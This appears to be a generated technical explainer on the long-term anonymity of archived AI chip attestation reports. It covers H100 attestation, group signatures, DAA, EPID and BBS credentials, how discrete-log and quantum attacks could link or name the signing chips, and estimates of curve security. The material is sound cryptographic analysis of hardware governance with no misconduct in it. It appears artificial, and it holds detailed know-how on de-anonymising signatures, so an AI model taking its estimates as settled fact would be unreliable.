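# Long-term anonymity of archived AI chip attestations

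## What is an anonymous chip report, and why would anyone store it?

An anonymous chip report is a signed statement about what a computer chip is running or doing. The signature proves that a genuine chip produced the statement without revealing which one. The technique was developed for security chips in personal computers, but it could also be used in overseeing artificial intelligence. Governments, AI companies and their customers want evidence about the specialised processors that train and run large models, including what firmware they run, which country they are in and how much work they have done. If the reports identified the chips, anyone who collected enough of them could also count the owner's chips and follow each one over time.

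An attestation report, whether anonymous or not, is a signed statement by a chip about its configuration or activity that someone can check remotely. An archive is a stored collection of these reports, whoever holds it. Someone with an archive of anonymous reports can wait years until mathematicians break the signature scheme or a secret key leaks, and then work out which chip signed each report. No AI chip on sale today appears to sign its reports anonymously, so chip designers can still decide whether to build chips that do, and which kind of signature to use.

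### How a chip proves what it is

Remote attestation lets a verifier, which can be a person or a program, check a distant machine without visiting it. The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, so that the machine's owner cannot replay an old answer. The chip then gathers measurements, each of which is a hash (a short digest) of a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Any change to the firmware changes its hash. The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce, using a private key held inside it. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the manufacturer's list of approved values.

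NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, works this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies it as the most relevant current chip for AI governance because its protected environment is on the AI accelerator itself rather than a neighbouring processor. NVIDIA leaves many of the details unpublished. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out the attestation process partly by intercepting reports and certificates as they passed through NVIDIA's software.

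During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses in each GPU's silicon, and nobody can change it afterwards. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. Someone checking a report has no reason to trust either key by itself, so the verifier also collects a chain of five certificates. The first certifies the attestation key and is signed by the Device Identity Key. The second, the Device Identity Certificate, certifies the Device Identity Key and is signed by an NVIDIA authority. The remaining three lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier keeps a local copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the one supplied by the driver.

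The Device Identity Certificate rules out anonymity. It belongs to a single GPU, and every report that the GPU signs can be traced back to it. Other chips with protected environments work the same way. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives a general account of these chips, in which the manufacturer certifies the signing key as uniquely identifying the chip. Gu and colleagues describe how the verifier of an H100 also asks an NVIDIA server whether each certificate is still valid. The query has to specify the certificate, so NVIDIA can learn which GPU someone is checking and when.

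### Group signatures and direct anonymous attestation

A group signature proves that a chip is genuine without including the certificate that identifies it. An issuer, most naturally the manufacturer, admits each chip to the group and gives it a credential. The chip signs reports using that credential and its own private value, the chip secret. Any verifier can check the signature against the group's single public key, so a valid signature from one chip looks like a valid signature from any other. The exception is the opening authority, which can use a secret opening key to identify the chip that signed any report.

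The issuer still matters after a chip has joined because it may keep a joining record that can link a credential to a serial number and, through that number, to a buyer.

Anonymity can fail to two degrees. Linking two reports means showing that they came from the same chip, without necessarily knowing which chip. Naming a report means showing which chip produced it. Linking alone still reveals a lot, because it lets someone count the chips that signed the reports in an archive.

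Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) is a family of anonymous signatures with an issuer, a chip and a verifier, but no opening authority, meaning nobody who can identify the chip behind a signature. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, adopted it for the security chips in ordinary computers. DAA suits a setting where nobody should be able to trace a machine from its signature. A regulator of AI chips may want to trace the rare report that shows a violation, which makes a group signature the more likely candidate, but a single key can then identify the chip behind every report.

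Chip makers would have to plan for either one. In a discussion of a similar problem, how to prove that a login key is genuine without revealing which key it is, Cloudflare says that anonymous schemes typically need hardware or software designed for the specific scheme.

### Who wants reports from AI chips, and how private they would be

Much of the political demand is a response to smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to use some means of detecting diverted chips. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking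 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

One way to meet such a requirement is a signed ping. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank IAPS, signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a one-way time of T milliseconds puts the chip within 200 × T kilometres of the server. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, each leg took at most about 5 milliseconds, and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. In the version that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, so the exchange is not anonymous.

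Other proposals do make privacy a goal, but usually privacy for the work done on the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a monitoring processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would let a developer prove facts about its use of computing power, for example to the other parties to a treaty, without revealing how it builds its models. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple) argues that, with today's technology, governments must either forgo oversight and risk misuse or sacrifice privacy to intrusive oversight, and that this kind of hardware would let them avoid both. These designs are meant to protect model weights, data and code. Hiding which chip signed a report is a separate goal, and no known proposal for AI chips specifies a group signature or DAA to achieve it.

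The two aims can also conflict. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) asks whether protected environments can robustly attest to the identity of a specific chip, and also how to keep them from enabling unnecessarily broad surveillance. In the case of smuggling, IAPS lists chips that have stopped reporting among the warning signs. If reports were anonymous, a regulator could not tell which chip had stopped, and an owner might use one chip to sign reports for ten unless the scheme allowed some linking. Anonymity fits better where the regulator checks every report against a rule, such as approved firmware or a ceiling on computation, and needs an identity only when a report breaks the rule.

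### What an archive contains

Verification often depends on past records. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that monitors capture evidence of every workload and that auditors later examine random samples. The inspecting side would hold only signed hashes, while the data centre's owner would store the underlying evidence for as long as audits might need it. Cankaya's design avoids relying on trusted chips, but the same reason for keeping records applies to a system built on chip reports. Location checks also need past records. IAPS suggests treating a sudden change in a chip's usual ping time as a sign that someone may have moved it.

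Companies also have commercial reasons to store these reports. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, checks the integrity of a customer's GPUs daily or on demand. It shows the results beside an inventory of the fleet and historical graphs of power consumption, temperature and errors. Its attestation feature works on the two newest GPU generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

An archive may hold the chip's own report or the result that a verification service issues after checking it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in such a result. None of them covers location or activity, so those would be additions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses signed pings for location and, for activity, counts of the arithmetic operations that a chip performs over a period.

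| Field | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The verifier's challenge | In use |
| Measurements | On the H100, 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings | In use |
| Versions and model | Driver version, firmware version, type of GPU | In use |
| Security state | Whether secure boot and debugging are on | In use |
| Device identifier | A number for the individual device | In use; an anonymous report would have to omit it |
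| Signature and certificates | Proof that a genuine chip signed | In use; a group signature would replace the identifying certificate |
| Time of receipt | Added by whoever stores the report | Depends on the holder |
| Ping time or location | Rough distance from known servers | Proposed |
| Operation count | Computation performed in a period | Proposed |

A new signature would achieve little if the device identifier stayed in the report beside it.

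Several parties may hold copies of the same report, and deleting one copy does not remove the others. The verifier receives the report by design. The cloud operator can log it as it passes through the operator's machines. A regulator may receive it directly or demand it afterwards, and an eavesdropper on the network may copy it if the connection is unencrypted or its encryption later fails. If the verifier relies on the manufacturer's checking service, as Fleet Intelligence does, the manufacturer receives it too.

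### What the archive would reveal

If an operator has 100,000 chips and each reports once a day for five years, the archive will hold about 180 million reports. While the signatures stay anonymous, a reader sees only firmware versions, times of receipt and perhaps regions. Someone who can link reports from the same chip can also count the chips, see when the operator bought more, and follow a group of them from one region to another. The chip registry that IAPS discusses would list each chip's serial number, buyer and place of deployment, so identifying a chip in the archive would lead to a company and perhaps to a building.

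Several fields in the reports could together reveal heavy training. IAPS notes that a large cluster of active chips in one area may indicate training, and that the cluster's size allows a rough estimate of the model's scale. An operation count would show this directly, along with when the training happened. Configuration reports might also help. The owner of an H100 normally checks the chip before starting confidential work, so thousands of checks on one morning suggest that a large job is starting. A rival could use these signs to work out how much computation went into a particular model. A government could use them to look for undeclared training or for the buyer whose chips left the country.

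Supporters of location checks respond that the reports reveal very little. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress points out that a ping gives only a chip's approximate location and shows nothing of what happens inside it. That is a fair description of one reply, but less so of several years of replies that someone can sort by chip. Suspicion of such mechanisms already affects trade. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reported that, after American calls for location verification, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA to ask whether its products contained backdoors. NVIDIA denies that they do.

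Some of this information loses value over time. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. An inventory older than that is a poor guide to its owner's present strength. The timing of a training run matters less to competitors once the model is on sale. Location data stays useful longer, because buildings and power connections last longer than chips. Evidence of smuggling or of a broken treaty may matter for as long as someone can be held responsible.

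### Harvest now, decrypt later

In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, someone collects protected data today in order to break the protection in future. The usual target is encrypted communication. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) divides the attack into three phases. In the harvest phase, the attacker copies encrypted traffic, which requires network access and some disk space but no ability to break codes. In the storage phase, the attacker keeps the copies and waits for a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. In the decrypt phase, the attacker uses such a computer to read the stored messages in bulk.

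The same strategy works against anonymity. *QADR* (2025), a design for anonymous data reporting, assumes an adversary who archives everything participants send and later uses a quantum computer to link them to their past submissions. The contents of archived chip reports may be readable from the start, so the attacker is after the signer's identity. Breaking an ordinary signature scheme in 2040 would only let someone forge signatures, and people could respond by refusing new ones made under it. Breaking an anonymous scheme could also reveal who made past signatures, and changing schemes later would not protect the copies already stored.

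Chip reports may also be easier to harvest than encrypted traffic, which an attacker has to intercept and often has to store along with much useless material. For this reason, *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza et al., 2026) treats the attack as an economic problem, with storage as one cost and the number of quantum computations as the other. Chip reports are small and already sorted, and some of the likely attackers receive them lawfully. At ten kilobytes each, the 180 million reports in the example above would take up less than two terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. The amount of computation needed to identify the signers depends on the algebra of the signature. If a report signed in 2027 is kept for fifteen years, its signature must still protect the signer's anonymity against the computers of 2042.

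## Which parts of a stored report hide the chip, and which can fail?

Whether a stored report keeps the chip hidden depends on a few values in the signature. Some contain the chip's identity in scrambled form, which an attacker with enough computing power can unscramble. The chip blinds the others with fresh random numbers, so they fit every chip in the group equally well, and no amount of computing power can identify the chip from them.

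### The Boneh–Boyen–Shacham signature

Boneh, Boyen and Shacham introduced the best-known short group signature in *Short Group Signatures* (2004). They had two uses in mind. Computers would attest to their software, and cars would broadcast their speed and position to nearby traffic, with a tamper-resistant chip signing each message. Intel later built its own attestation scheme on theirs.

The scheme works with points on an elliptic curve. Combining two points gives a third, and u^a means a copies of the point u combined. Computing u^a from u and a is quick even when a has dozens of digits. Recovering a from u and u^a is the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody has publicly solved at the sizes real schemes use. A pairing-based scheme needs special curves with a map e, called the pairing, for which e(P^a, Q^b) = e(P, Q)^(ab). The pairing lets a verifier check how secret exponents are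 related without learning them.

To set up the group, the issuer picks a secret number γ and publishes w = g2^γ, where g1 and g2 are fixed public points. Each chip receives a credential (A, d) that satisfies A^(γ+d) = g1. Making a new credential requires γ, but checking one does not, because a valid pair satisfies e(A, w·g2^d) = e(g1, g2). The opening key is a pair of numbers, x1 and x2. The public key contains three more points, u, v and h, which satisfy u^x1 = v^x2 = h.

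When the chip signs a report, it picks two random numbers, a and b, and encrypts its A as three points:

- T1 = u^a
- T2 = v^b
- T3 = A·h^(a+b)

The opening authority raises T1 to the power x1 to get h^a, and T2 to the power x2 to get h^b. It then divides T3 by both to get A.

The signature also contains six numbers that form a zero-knowledge proof. It proves that the chip holds a valid credential and that T1, T2 and T3 encrypt the A from that credential, and it reveals nothing else. One of the six numbers is a hash that also covers the report's contents, so the proof doubles as a signature on the report. At the sizes chosen in 2004, the whole signature takes 192 bytes.

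All the danger to anonymity comes from the three points, T1, T2 and T3. Boneh and colleagues prove that, once these are fixed, someone who knows nothing about the credential could generate the rest of the proof with exactly the same probabilities as the real chip. Their argument lets this person choose the hash value first, which a forger cannot do. An attacker therefore learns nothing from the six numbers beyond what the three points already reveal.

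### Two logarithms open the whole archive

The attacker wants x1, the discrete logarithm of h to the base u, and x2, the discrete logarithm of h to the base v. All three points are published. Neither calculation involves a report, so the attacker can finish both before getting hold of the archive. Finishing them gives the attacker the same key as the opening authority. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips and 180 million reports, the attacker can open every report with those two logarithms, along with anything the group signs later under the same public key.

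A small example shows how the attack works. It uses one key instead of two, and whole numbers modulo 23 (the remainder after dividing by 23) instead of curve points. The public base is g = 2 and the opening key is 7, so the public key is h = 2^7 = 128, which reduces to 13. A chip with the credential A = 8 picks the random number a = 4. Its report contains g^4 = 16 and A·h^4 = 8 × 18 = 144, which reduces to 6, so the archive stores the pair (16, 6).

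The attacker finds the key without using the report, by listing the powers of 2 modulo 23, which are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18 and 13. The seventh is h, so the key is 7. Now 16^7 leaves 18, and dividing 6 by 18 modulo 23 gives the credential, 8, because 8 × 18 leaves 6. If the same chip signs again with a = 2, its report is (4, 18), which looks unrelated to the first. The same key still recovers the credential, because 4^7 leaves 8, and 18 divided by 8 is 8, since 8 × 8 leaves 18.

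Finding the key took seven steps here. On a 256-bit curve, the list of powers would have about 10^77 entries, so the attacker needs a much better method than listing them or a different kind of computer.

Boneh and colleagues used two keys because the one-key version is unsafe on some pairing curves. On those curves, anyone who guesses a credential A can test the guess by checking whether e(T1, h) = e(g, T2/A), where T1 and T2 are the two numbers in the toy report. No such test is known for the two-key version, and they assume in their proof of anonymity that none exists, which they call the Decision Linear assumption.

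The assumption could fail even if discrete logarithms remain hard. Suppose someone finds a fast test for whether three points have the form u^a, v^b, h^(a+b). If two reports came from the same chip, dividing one report's three points by the other's cancels A and leaves three points of that form. The test would therefore show whether two reports came from the same chip, without computing any logarithms. Anyone with a list of credentials could also use it to identify the signers.

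### DAA and EPID put a tag in every report

DAA has no master key for an attacker to find. Its weak point is the mechanism for detecting rogue chips, described in Camenisch's *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (2007). Every report carries a base point B and a tag K = B^f, where f is the chip's secret. If someone extracts f from a chip and publishes it, verifiers can raise the B in each new report to the power f and reject the report if the result equals K.

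Intel's version is Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Billions of chips contain it, according to *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders). *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (Brickell and Li) gives the core of the signature as eight values: B, K, T, c, sx, sf, sa and sb. K is the tag, computed as K = B^f. T is the blinded credential, computed as T = A·h2^a, where h2 is a public point and a is random. The last five values form the proof.

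Intel's *BasicSignature Struct Reference*, from the documentation for its EPID 2.0 software, lists the same eight fields. It places B and K on the pairing curve, so the tag in this software is only as strong as that curve. Brickell and Li's paper also allows a separate ordinary curve for the tag.

FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022), a DAA specification for login devices, deliberately leaves out the "basename", a fixed base with which a verifier could recognise a returning device, but its signatures still contain a tag. Each signature consists of c, s, R, S, T, W and n, where S is a base and W = S^f is the tag. Verifiers use S and W to check the signature against the list of leaked secrets. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, observed that all pairing-based DAA schemes at the time used the same kind of tag.

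An attacker who computes the discrete logarithm of K to the base B learns the chip's secret, f. The attacker can then test every other report as a verifier would with a leaked secret, by checking whether the report's K equals its B raised to the power f. Every match came from the same chip. Brickell and Li knew that anyone holding f could trace all of a chip's earlier signatures, and they deliberately kept this feature to penalize devices whose secrets had leaked. They reasoned that an issuer could not abuse it because the issuer would not know f, which is true as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

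To sort the whole archive, the attacker picks any unmatched report, computes one logarithm, sweeps the archive for matches and repeats the process with the remaining reports. This takes one logarithm per chip, or 100,000 for the example fleet, compared with two for the group signature. With 180 million reports, the sweeps would require about nine trillion checks, each a single exponentiation. If one processor core can do 10,000 checks a second, a thousand cores would finish in about ten days. An attacker who cares about only one suspicious report needs one logarithm and one sweep.

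Whether reports can be linked also depends on how the base B is chosen. If the chip picks a random B each time, nobody can link its reports without an attack. If a verifier dictates the base, the same chip always produces the same K, and anyone can link the reports it sends to that verifier. In their slides *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, Brickell and Li suggest a compromise for a video service, which is to change the base daily so that two machines cannot both use one stolen key on the same day. A daily base would also catch the owner, mentioned earlier, who uses one AI chip to sign for ten.

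Daily bases would also reduce the computation needed to sort the archive. All the chips share the same base each day, so an attacker who has found every f can calculate each chip's tag for each day and look it up in the archive. Over five years, that takes about 180 million exponentiations instead of nine trillion.

### What no amount of computing can undo

The second number in the toy report, 6, would still hide the chip if the attacker had nothing else. Modulo 23, it equals 8 × 13^4, but also 9 × 13^10. The toy system has eleven possible credentials, the powers of 2 modulo 23, and each gives 6 for exactly one choice of the random number. An attacker with only the 6 therefore has no reason to prefer one credential over another. The first number, 16, reveals the credential because it shows that a was 4, which leaves only A = 8. The chip includes that number so that the opening authority can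 open the report.

A value like the 6 on its own is a perfectly hiding commitment, meaning that it fits every possible secret equally well, so even unlimited computing power reveals nothing about which secret is inside. Anonymity that rests only on such values is unconditional. In the 2004 group signature, T3 would be perfectly hiding if the signature did not also include T1 and T2. An opening authority needs some extra information of this kind, so it is hard to see how a report could be openable and also hide its signer unconditionally. EPID's blinded credential, T = A·h2^a, comes without such extra values, so it hides A unconditionally. Of the values in EPID's core signature, only the tag puts the chip's identity at risk.

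The zero-knowledge proofs used here continue to hide f for a similar reason. To prove knowledge of f, the chip picks a random number r and publishes s = r + c·f, where c is the hash. For any f an attacker guesses, some r would have given the same s, so the proof alone cannot reveal which f is right, although a tag beside it can.

This depends on good random numbers. If a chip uses the same r in two reports, subtracting one s from the other leaves (c − c′)·f, and dividing by c − c′ gives the secret f. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025), a draft internet standard, warns that repeated or predictable random numbers can expose what a proof should hide. It also recommends expanding one truly random seed with a deterministic generator, partly because this gives an attacker less opportunity to leak data through the random bits. A chip that did this would stay anonymous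 only as long as the generator remained secure, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed. This is still much safer than relying on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, because a method for computing them would not help an attacker break a good generator.

### Credentials with neither a tag nor an opening authority

The draft by Looker and colleagues describes BBS, a scheme that relies only on this kind of hiding. The name is confusing because it comes from Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, who designed the 2004 group signature. *Revisiting BBS Signatures*, by Tessaro and Zhu, recounts that the credential inside that group signature was useful by itself, and that later work turned it into a separate signature scheme. Today's BBS credentials keep the algebra of A but leave out the encryption that let an authority open a signature.

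In these schemes, A satisfies A^(γ+d) = M, where M is a point calculated from the facts the issuer certified. The holder picks two random numbers, r and t, and shows A′ = A^(rt) and M′ = M^t. It also shows a third point, A″ = M′^r / A′^d, which equals A′^γ, and adds a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated everything correctly. The first two points are random and independent of each other, and the third depends only on the first and on γ, which is the same for every holder. So for any credential in the group, some choice of r and t would have produced the same three points.

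FIDO's signature also randomises its credential, but it raises all four points to the same random power, so the relation W = S^f still holds.

Looker and colleagues explain that an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can recover the issuer's secret key and forge new credentials and proofs. But even with that key and unlimited computing power, the attacker cannot tell which credential was used to create an old proof. The researchers call this everlasting privacy. The holder can also bind any text it chooses to the proof, including a verifier's nonce, so a chip could sign attestation reports this way.

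The protection covers only the cryptography. A proof reveals which issuer key to check it against, so if a manufacturer used a separate key for each large customer, every report would identify the customer. Looker and colleagues give the same warning about any unusual combination of disclosed facts. In a chip report, a rare firmware version would be an example.

In return, the regulator cannot trace a report that shows a violation back to its chip, or count the chips behind a set of reports. If a thief extracts a credential and uses it quietly, verifiers have no tag that would let them detect the theft.

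Restoring the tag brings back the old problem. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) adds a pseudonym that stays constant within one context, such as one verifier, and changes between contexts. The holder calculates it by raising a point to a secret power, as in DAA, and Kalos and Bernstein promise only that linking pseudonyms across contexts is computationally infeasible. At a standards meeting recorded in W3C's *[MINUTES] Data Integrity 2025-04-25* (2025), Bernstein explained that plain BBS proofs withstand a quantum computer because they use fresh random numbers each time, but a pseudonym built on a single secret doesn't offer the same protection.

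The remedy discussed there was to give each holder many secrets instead of one. An attacker who takes the logarithm of a pseudonym then learns only one equation in n unknowns, and even n equations are consistent with n different holders. W3C's *[MINUTES] Data Integrity 2025-04-04* (2025) records a suggestion of n = 100, with the warning that wallets would have to count pseudonyms and stop at the limit. A chip that used one pseudonym a week would reach that limit in just under two years, and would need 260 secrets to last five. The group also considered making pseudonyms with a hash function, which is simpler and should resist quantum computers but does not hide the holder unconditionally.

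### From linked reports to named chips

An attacker who breaks the signature can usually only link the reports to each other. To identify the chips, the attacker also needs the joining records, and how much those records help varies by scheme.

In the 2004 group signature, every report from the same chip opens to the same A, which serves as a pseudonym. To identify the chip, the attacker also needs the issuer's list of which A went to which chip. The opening authority needs that list too, so the issuer cannot delete it without making the authority useless. Boneh and colleagues describe an extension in which each chip adds its own secret number to stop the issuer from forging signatures, but the issuer still calculates A and can record it. Their revocation method publishes the credentials of revoked chips, so anyone who has opened the archive can pick out those chips' reports without the issuer's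 list.

In FIDO's scheme, the chip joins by sending the issuer Q = B^f, where B is a point the issuer has just chosen for it. If the device is a TPM, the standard security chip in personal computers, and joins remotely, it also sends an endorsement certificate that identifies it. The issuer must check that the certificate has not been used to join before, so it has to keep some record of which devices have joined. If it also keeps B and Q, an attacker who has recovered f from a report can raise each B to that power and look for the matching Q. An attacker can also start from a particular chip, compute the logarithm of its Q to get f, and then search the archive for its reports.

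EPID can do better because the chip joins by sending C = h1^f·h2^y′, with y′ random, which is a perfectly hiding commitment to f. Even an attacker who has broken every tag in the archive and stolen every C with its serial number cannot match an f to a C, because any f fits any C. The issuer also knows each chip's A, but the reports hide A unconditionally. In this form of EPID, an attacker may be able to link all the reports from the same chip but still cannot use the joining records to identify it.

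That result depends on details that the people running the issuer might change for convenience:

- Brickell and Li's security proof requires chips to join one at a time. To let many join at once, they suggest that each chip could also send f in encrypted form. The issuer's records would then contain a ciphertext that someone may break later.
- In the slides, their example of a government identity card stores a tag made with f when the card is issued, in case the holder later goes on a watch list. An attacker who knows f can test it against that tag.
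- In the system that Intel describes for device makers, the issuer generates the chips' private keys. An issuer that keeps copies can name every report without any attack on the mathematics, and so can anyone who steals the copies.

| Scheme | Discrete logarithms needed to link every report | Joining record needed to name the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Boneh–Boyen–Shacham group signature | Two in total | The issuer's list of A values |
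| FIDO's version of DAA | One per chip | B and Q, kept with the chip's identity |
| EPID, chip chooses f | One per chip | A stored tag or an encrypted copy of f; the commitment C is no help |
| EPID, issuer generates f | One per chip, or none with the issuer's copies | The issuer's copies of f |
| BBS credential without a tag | Impossible at any number | None would help |

An attacker who lacks the joining records can still identify a chip from outside knowledge. For example, an inspector may have requested a report while standing beside a particular machine, or a cloud operator may have logged a network address next to a report. Once the attacker has linked the archived reports that came from the same chip, identifying one of them identifies the source of them all, even under EPID with a blinded C. With an untagged BBS credential, knowing where one report came from reveals nothing about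 the others.

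## How close are pairing-based schemes to being broken?

Every attack in the previous section starts by computing a discrete logarithm. As of early December 2026, nobody has published a practical way to do this on the pairing-friendly curves in common use. But the safety margin has been shrinking since 2016. On 6 December, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, told people to treat one of the most common pairing curves as insecure, even against ordinary computers.

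### Two routes to the same logarithm

An attacker can compute a logarithm on a pairing-friendly curve directly, or use the pairing to move the problem into a finite field (a number system with its own addition and multiplication) and compute it there.

On the curve, the best publicly known method searches for collisions. To find x from g and h = g^x, the attacker computes g^a·h^b for many random pairs (a, b) until two pairs give the same result. In the toy system from the previous section, with g = 2, h = 13 and arithmetic modulo 23, the pairs (1, 1) and (5, 2) both give 3. Since h = g^x, this means g^(1 + x) = g^(5 + 2x). The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so 1 + x and 5 + 2x must be equal up to a multiple of 11. Setting them equal gives x = −4, and adding 11 gives 7, the opening key.

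In a group with r elements, an attacker usually finds a collision after about √r attempts. Finding one in a curve group whose size is a 254-bit number therefore takes about 2^127 attempts, which cryptographers call 127 bits of security. Each extra bit of security doubles the attacker's work.

The second route exists because e(u^x, Q) = e(u, Q)^x. If h = u^x, the attacker can pair both u and h with Q, and the second result is the first raised to the same power x. On the curves that matter here, these results belong to a field with p^12 elements, where p is the prime used for the curve's coordinates. An element of this field is about twelve times as long as a coordinate, or roughly 3,000 bits for a 254-bit p.

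The longer numbers are easier to attack than their length suggests, because many of them factor. For example, since 6 = 2 × 3, the logarithm of 6 is the logarithm of 2 plus the logarithm of 3. An attacker can collect many such relations and solve them together as linear equations. The number field sieve is the most powerful known method of doing this, and nobody has found a similar shortcut for the points on a well-chosen curve. A scheme is only as secure as the group that is easiest to attack. NCC Group's *Estimating the bit security of pairing friendly curves* explains that the discrete logarithm has to be hard in all three groups that a pairing involves: the two groups of curve points that supply its inputs and the group in the field that contains its results.

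The method of attack also affects how well a large archive is protected by DAA's requirement that an attacker compute a separate logarithm for each chip. Most of the sieve's work goes into relations that hold for the whole field, so after computing the first logarithm, an attacker can compute others with far less work. Collision searches share less work between logarithms. Finding 100,000 logarithms on the same curve takes about 316 times as long as finding one, because the time grows with the square root of the number of logarithms.

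### The sieve improvements of 2016

BN254 is a Barreto–Naehrig (BN) curve. The prime for each BN curve comes from the formula p = 36t⁴ + 36t³ + 24t² + 6t + 1, where t is a much smaller number (62 bits for BN254). This formula makes the pairing possible, but it also gives the prime a regular structure that attackers can exploit with the sieve.

Designers originally chose curves of BN254's size for 128-bit security. *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (Sakemi, Kanno and Wahby, 2026) recounts that Kim and Barbulescu presented exTNFS, a more efficient number field sieve, at CRYPTO 2016. For fields such as p^12, exTNFS lets the attacker work with smaller numbers, which are more likely to factor into small primes, and a special variant exploits primes generated by a formula. These attacks cut BN254's estimated security by more than 20 bits. *Praxis* (2026) cites an estimate by Aranha, El Housni and Guillevic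 that the fastest known attack on BN254 takes about 2^103 operations.

*Finesse* (2025), a paper on designing hardware for pairings, estimates 100 bits of security for the same curve. The table compares its estimates for five curves. The figures for attacking the curve itself are half the bit length of the group's size, following the square-root rule.

| Curve | Security on the curve alone | Length of a field element | Overall security according to *Finesse* |
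|---|---|---|---|
| BN254 | 127 bits | 3,039 bits | 100 bits |
| BLS12-381 | 127 bits | 4,569 bits | 123 bits |
| BN462 | 231 bits | 5,535 bits | 130 bits |
| BN638 | 319 bits | 7,647 bits | 153 bits |
| BLS24-509 | 204 bits | 12,202 bits | 192 bits |

On all five curves, the field is the weaker side. The estimates are uncertain by a few bits. *Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption* (2025) puts BLS12-381 at about 126 bits. It also reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, was considering BLS12-381 as the optimistic choice for 128-bit security and BN462 as the conservative one. Most applications prefer BLS12-381 because it is faster.

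A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would need about 40,000 years for the estimated 2^100 operations to break BN254, and about 340 billion years for the estimated 2^123 operations to break BLS12-381. Before this machine could finish in a year, someone would have to reduce the number of operations by a factor of about 40,000 for BN254, or about 340 billion for BLS12-381.

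The standard anonymous schemes for chips mostly date from before 2016 and use BN curves. Intel's EPID 2.0 uses a 256-bit curve, the TPM standard includes 256-bit and 638-bit curves, and FIDO's specification allows 256, 512 and 638 bits. The 256-bit curves are similar to BN254 and have only slightly larger fields, so their security should also be around 100 bits. The draft standard for BBS credentials uses BLS12-381, but a BBS proof without a tag would keep its holder anonymous even if the curve were completely broken.

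### What a quantum computer would do

Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, solves both problems. It uses the same expression as the collision search, g^a·h^b, but finds the pattern that all the collisions share. Because h = g^x, adding x to a and subtracting 1 from b never changes the result.

A quantum computer can evaluate the expression for every pair (a, b) together, in a superposition. Measuring the machine immediately afterwards would give only one random result, so the algorithm first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the possibilities reinforce or cancel each other. The measurement can then only give pairs (c, d) for which d = x·c, so dividing d by c gives x. In the toy system, one run might give (3, 10). The attacker then finds that x is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11.

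Longer keys offer little protection against a quantum computer. Collision search takes twice as long for every two bits added to the group size, but the work in Shor's algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits. An attacker could run Shor's algorithm in the field or on the curve, and would choose the curve because its numbers are about twelve times shorter. Breaking BN638 would take a machine two or three times as large as breaking BN254, which might delay an attack by a few years.

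Researchers usually estimate the size of this machine for secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses. It has no useful pairing, but its coordinates are almost the same length as BN254's, so attacking either curve should take a machine of similar size. The estimates count logical qubits, each built from many error-prone physical qubits, and Toffoli gates, basic operations that tend to account for most of the running time.

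A standard design from 2017 needed 2,330 logical qubits for one point addition, the step that the attack repeats. In March 2026 Google published a much lower estimate but withheld the circuits. André Schrottenloher openly reproduced them within two months, and a public competition has since reduced the requirement further. A design by Luo and colleagues needs 835 logical qubits and about 1.7 billion Toffoli gates for the full attack. Three 256-bit registers take up 768 of the qubits, so few others can be removed without changing the approach. The full attack may need a few more qubits, because it is unclear whether the 835 include all those that control the repeated additions.

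The running time depends on hardware that does not exist yet. Running 1.7 billion Toffoli gates would take about 28 minutes at one microsecond per gate, or about 19 days at one millisecond per gate. The same layout applied to BLS12-381, which has 381-bit coordinates, would need roughly 1,200 logical qubits and a little more than twice the 1.7 billion gates.

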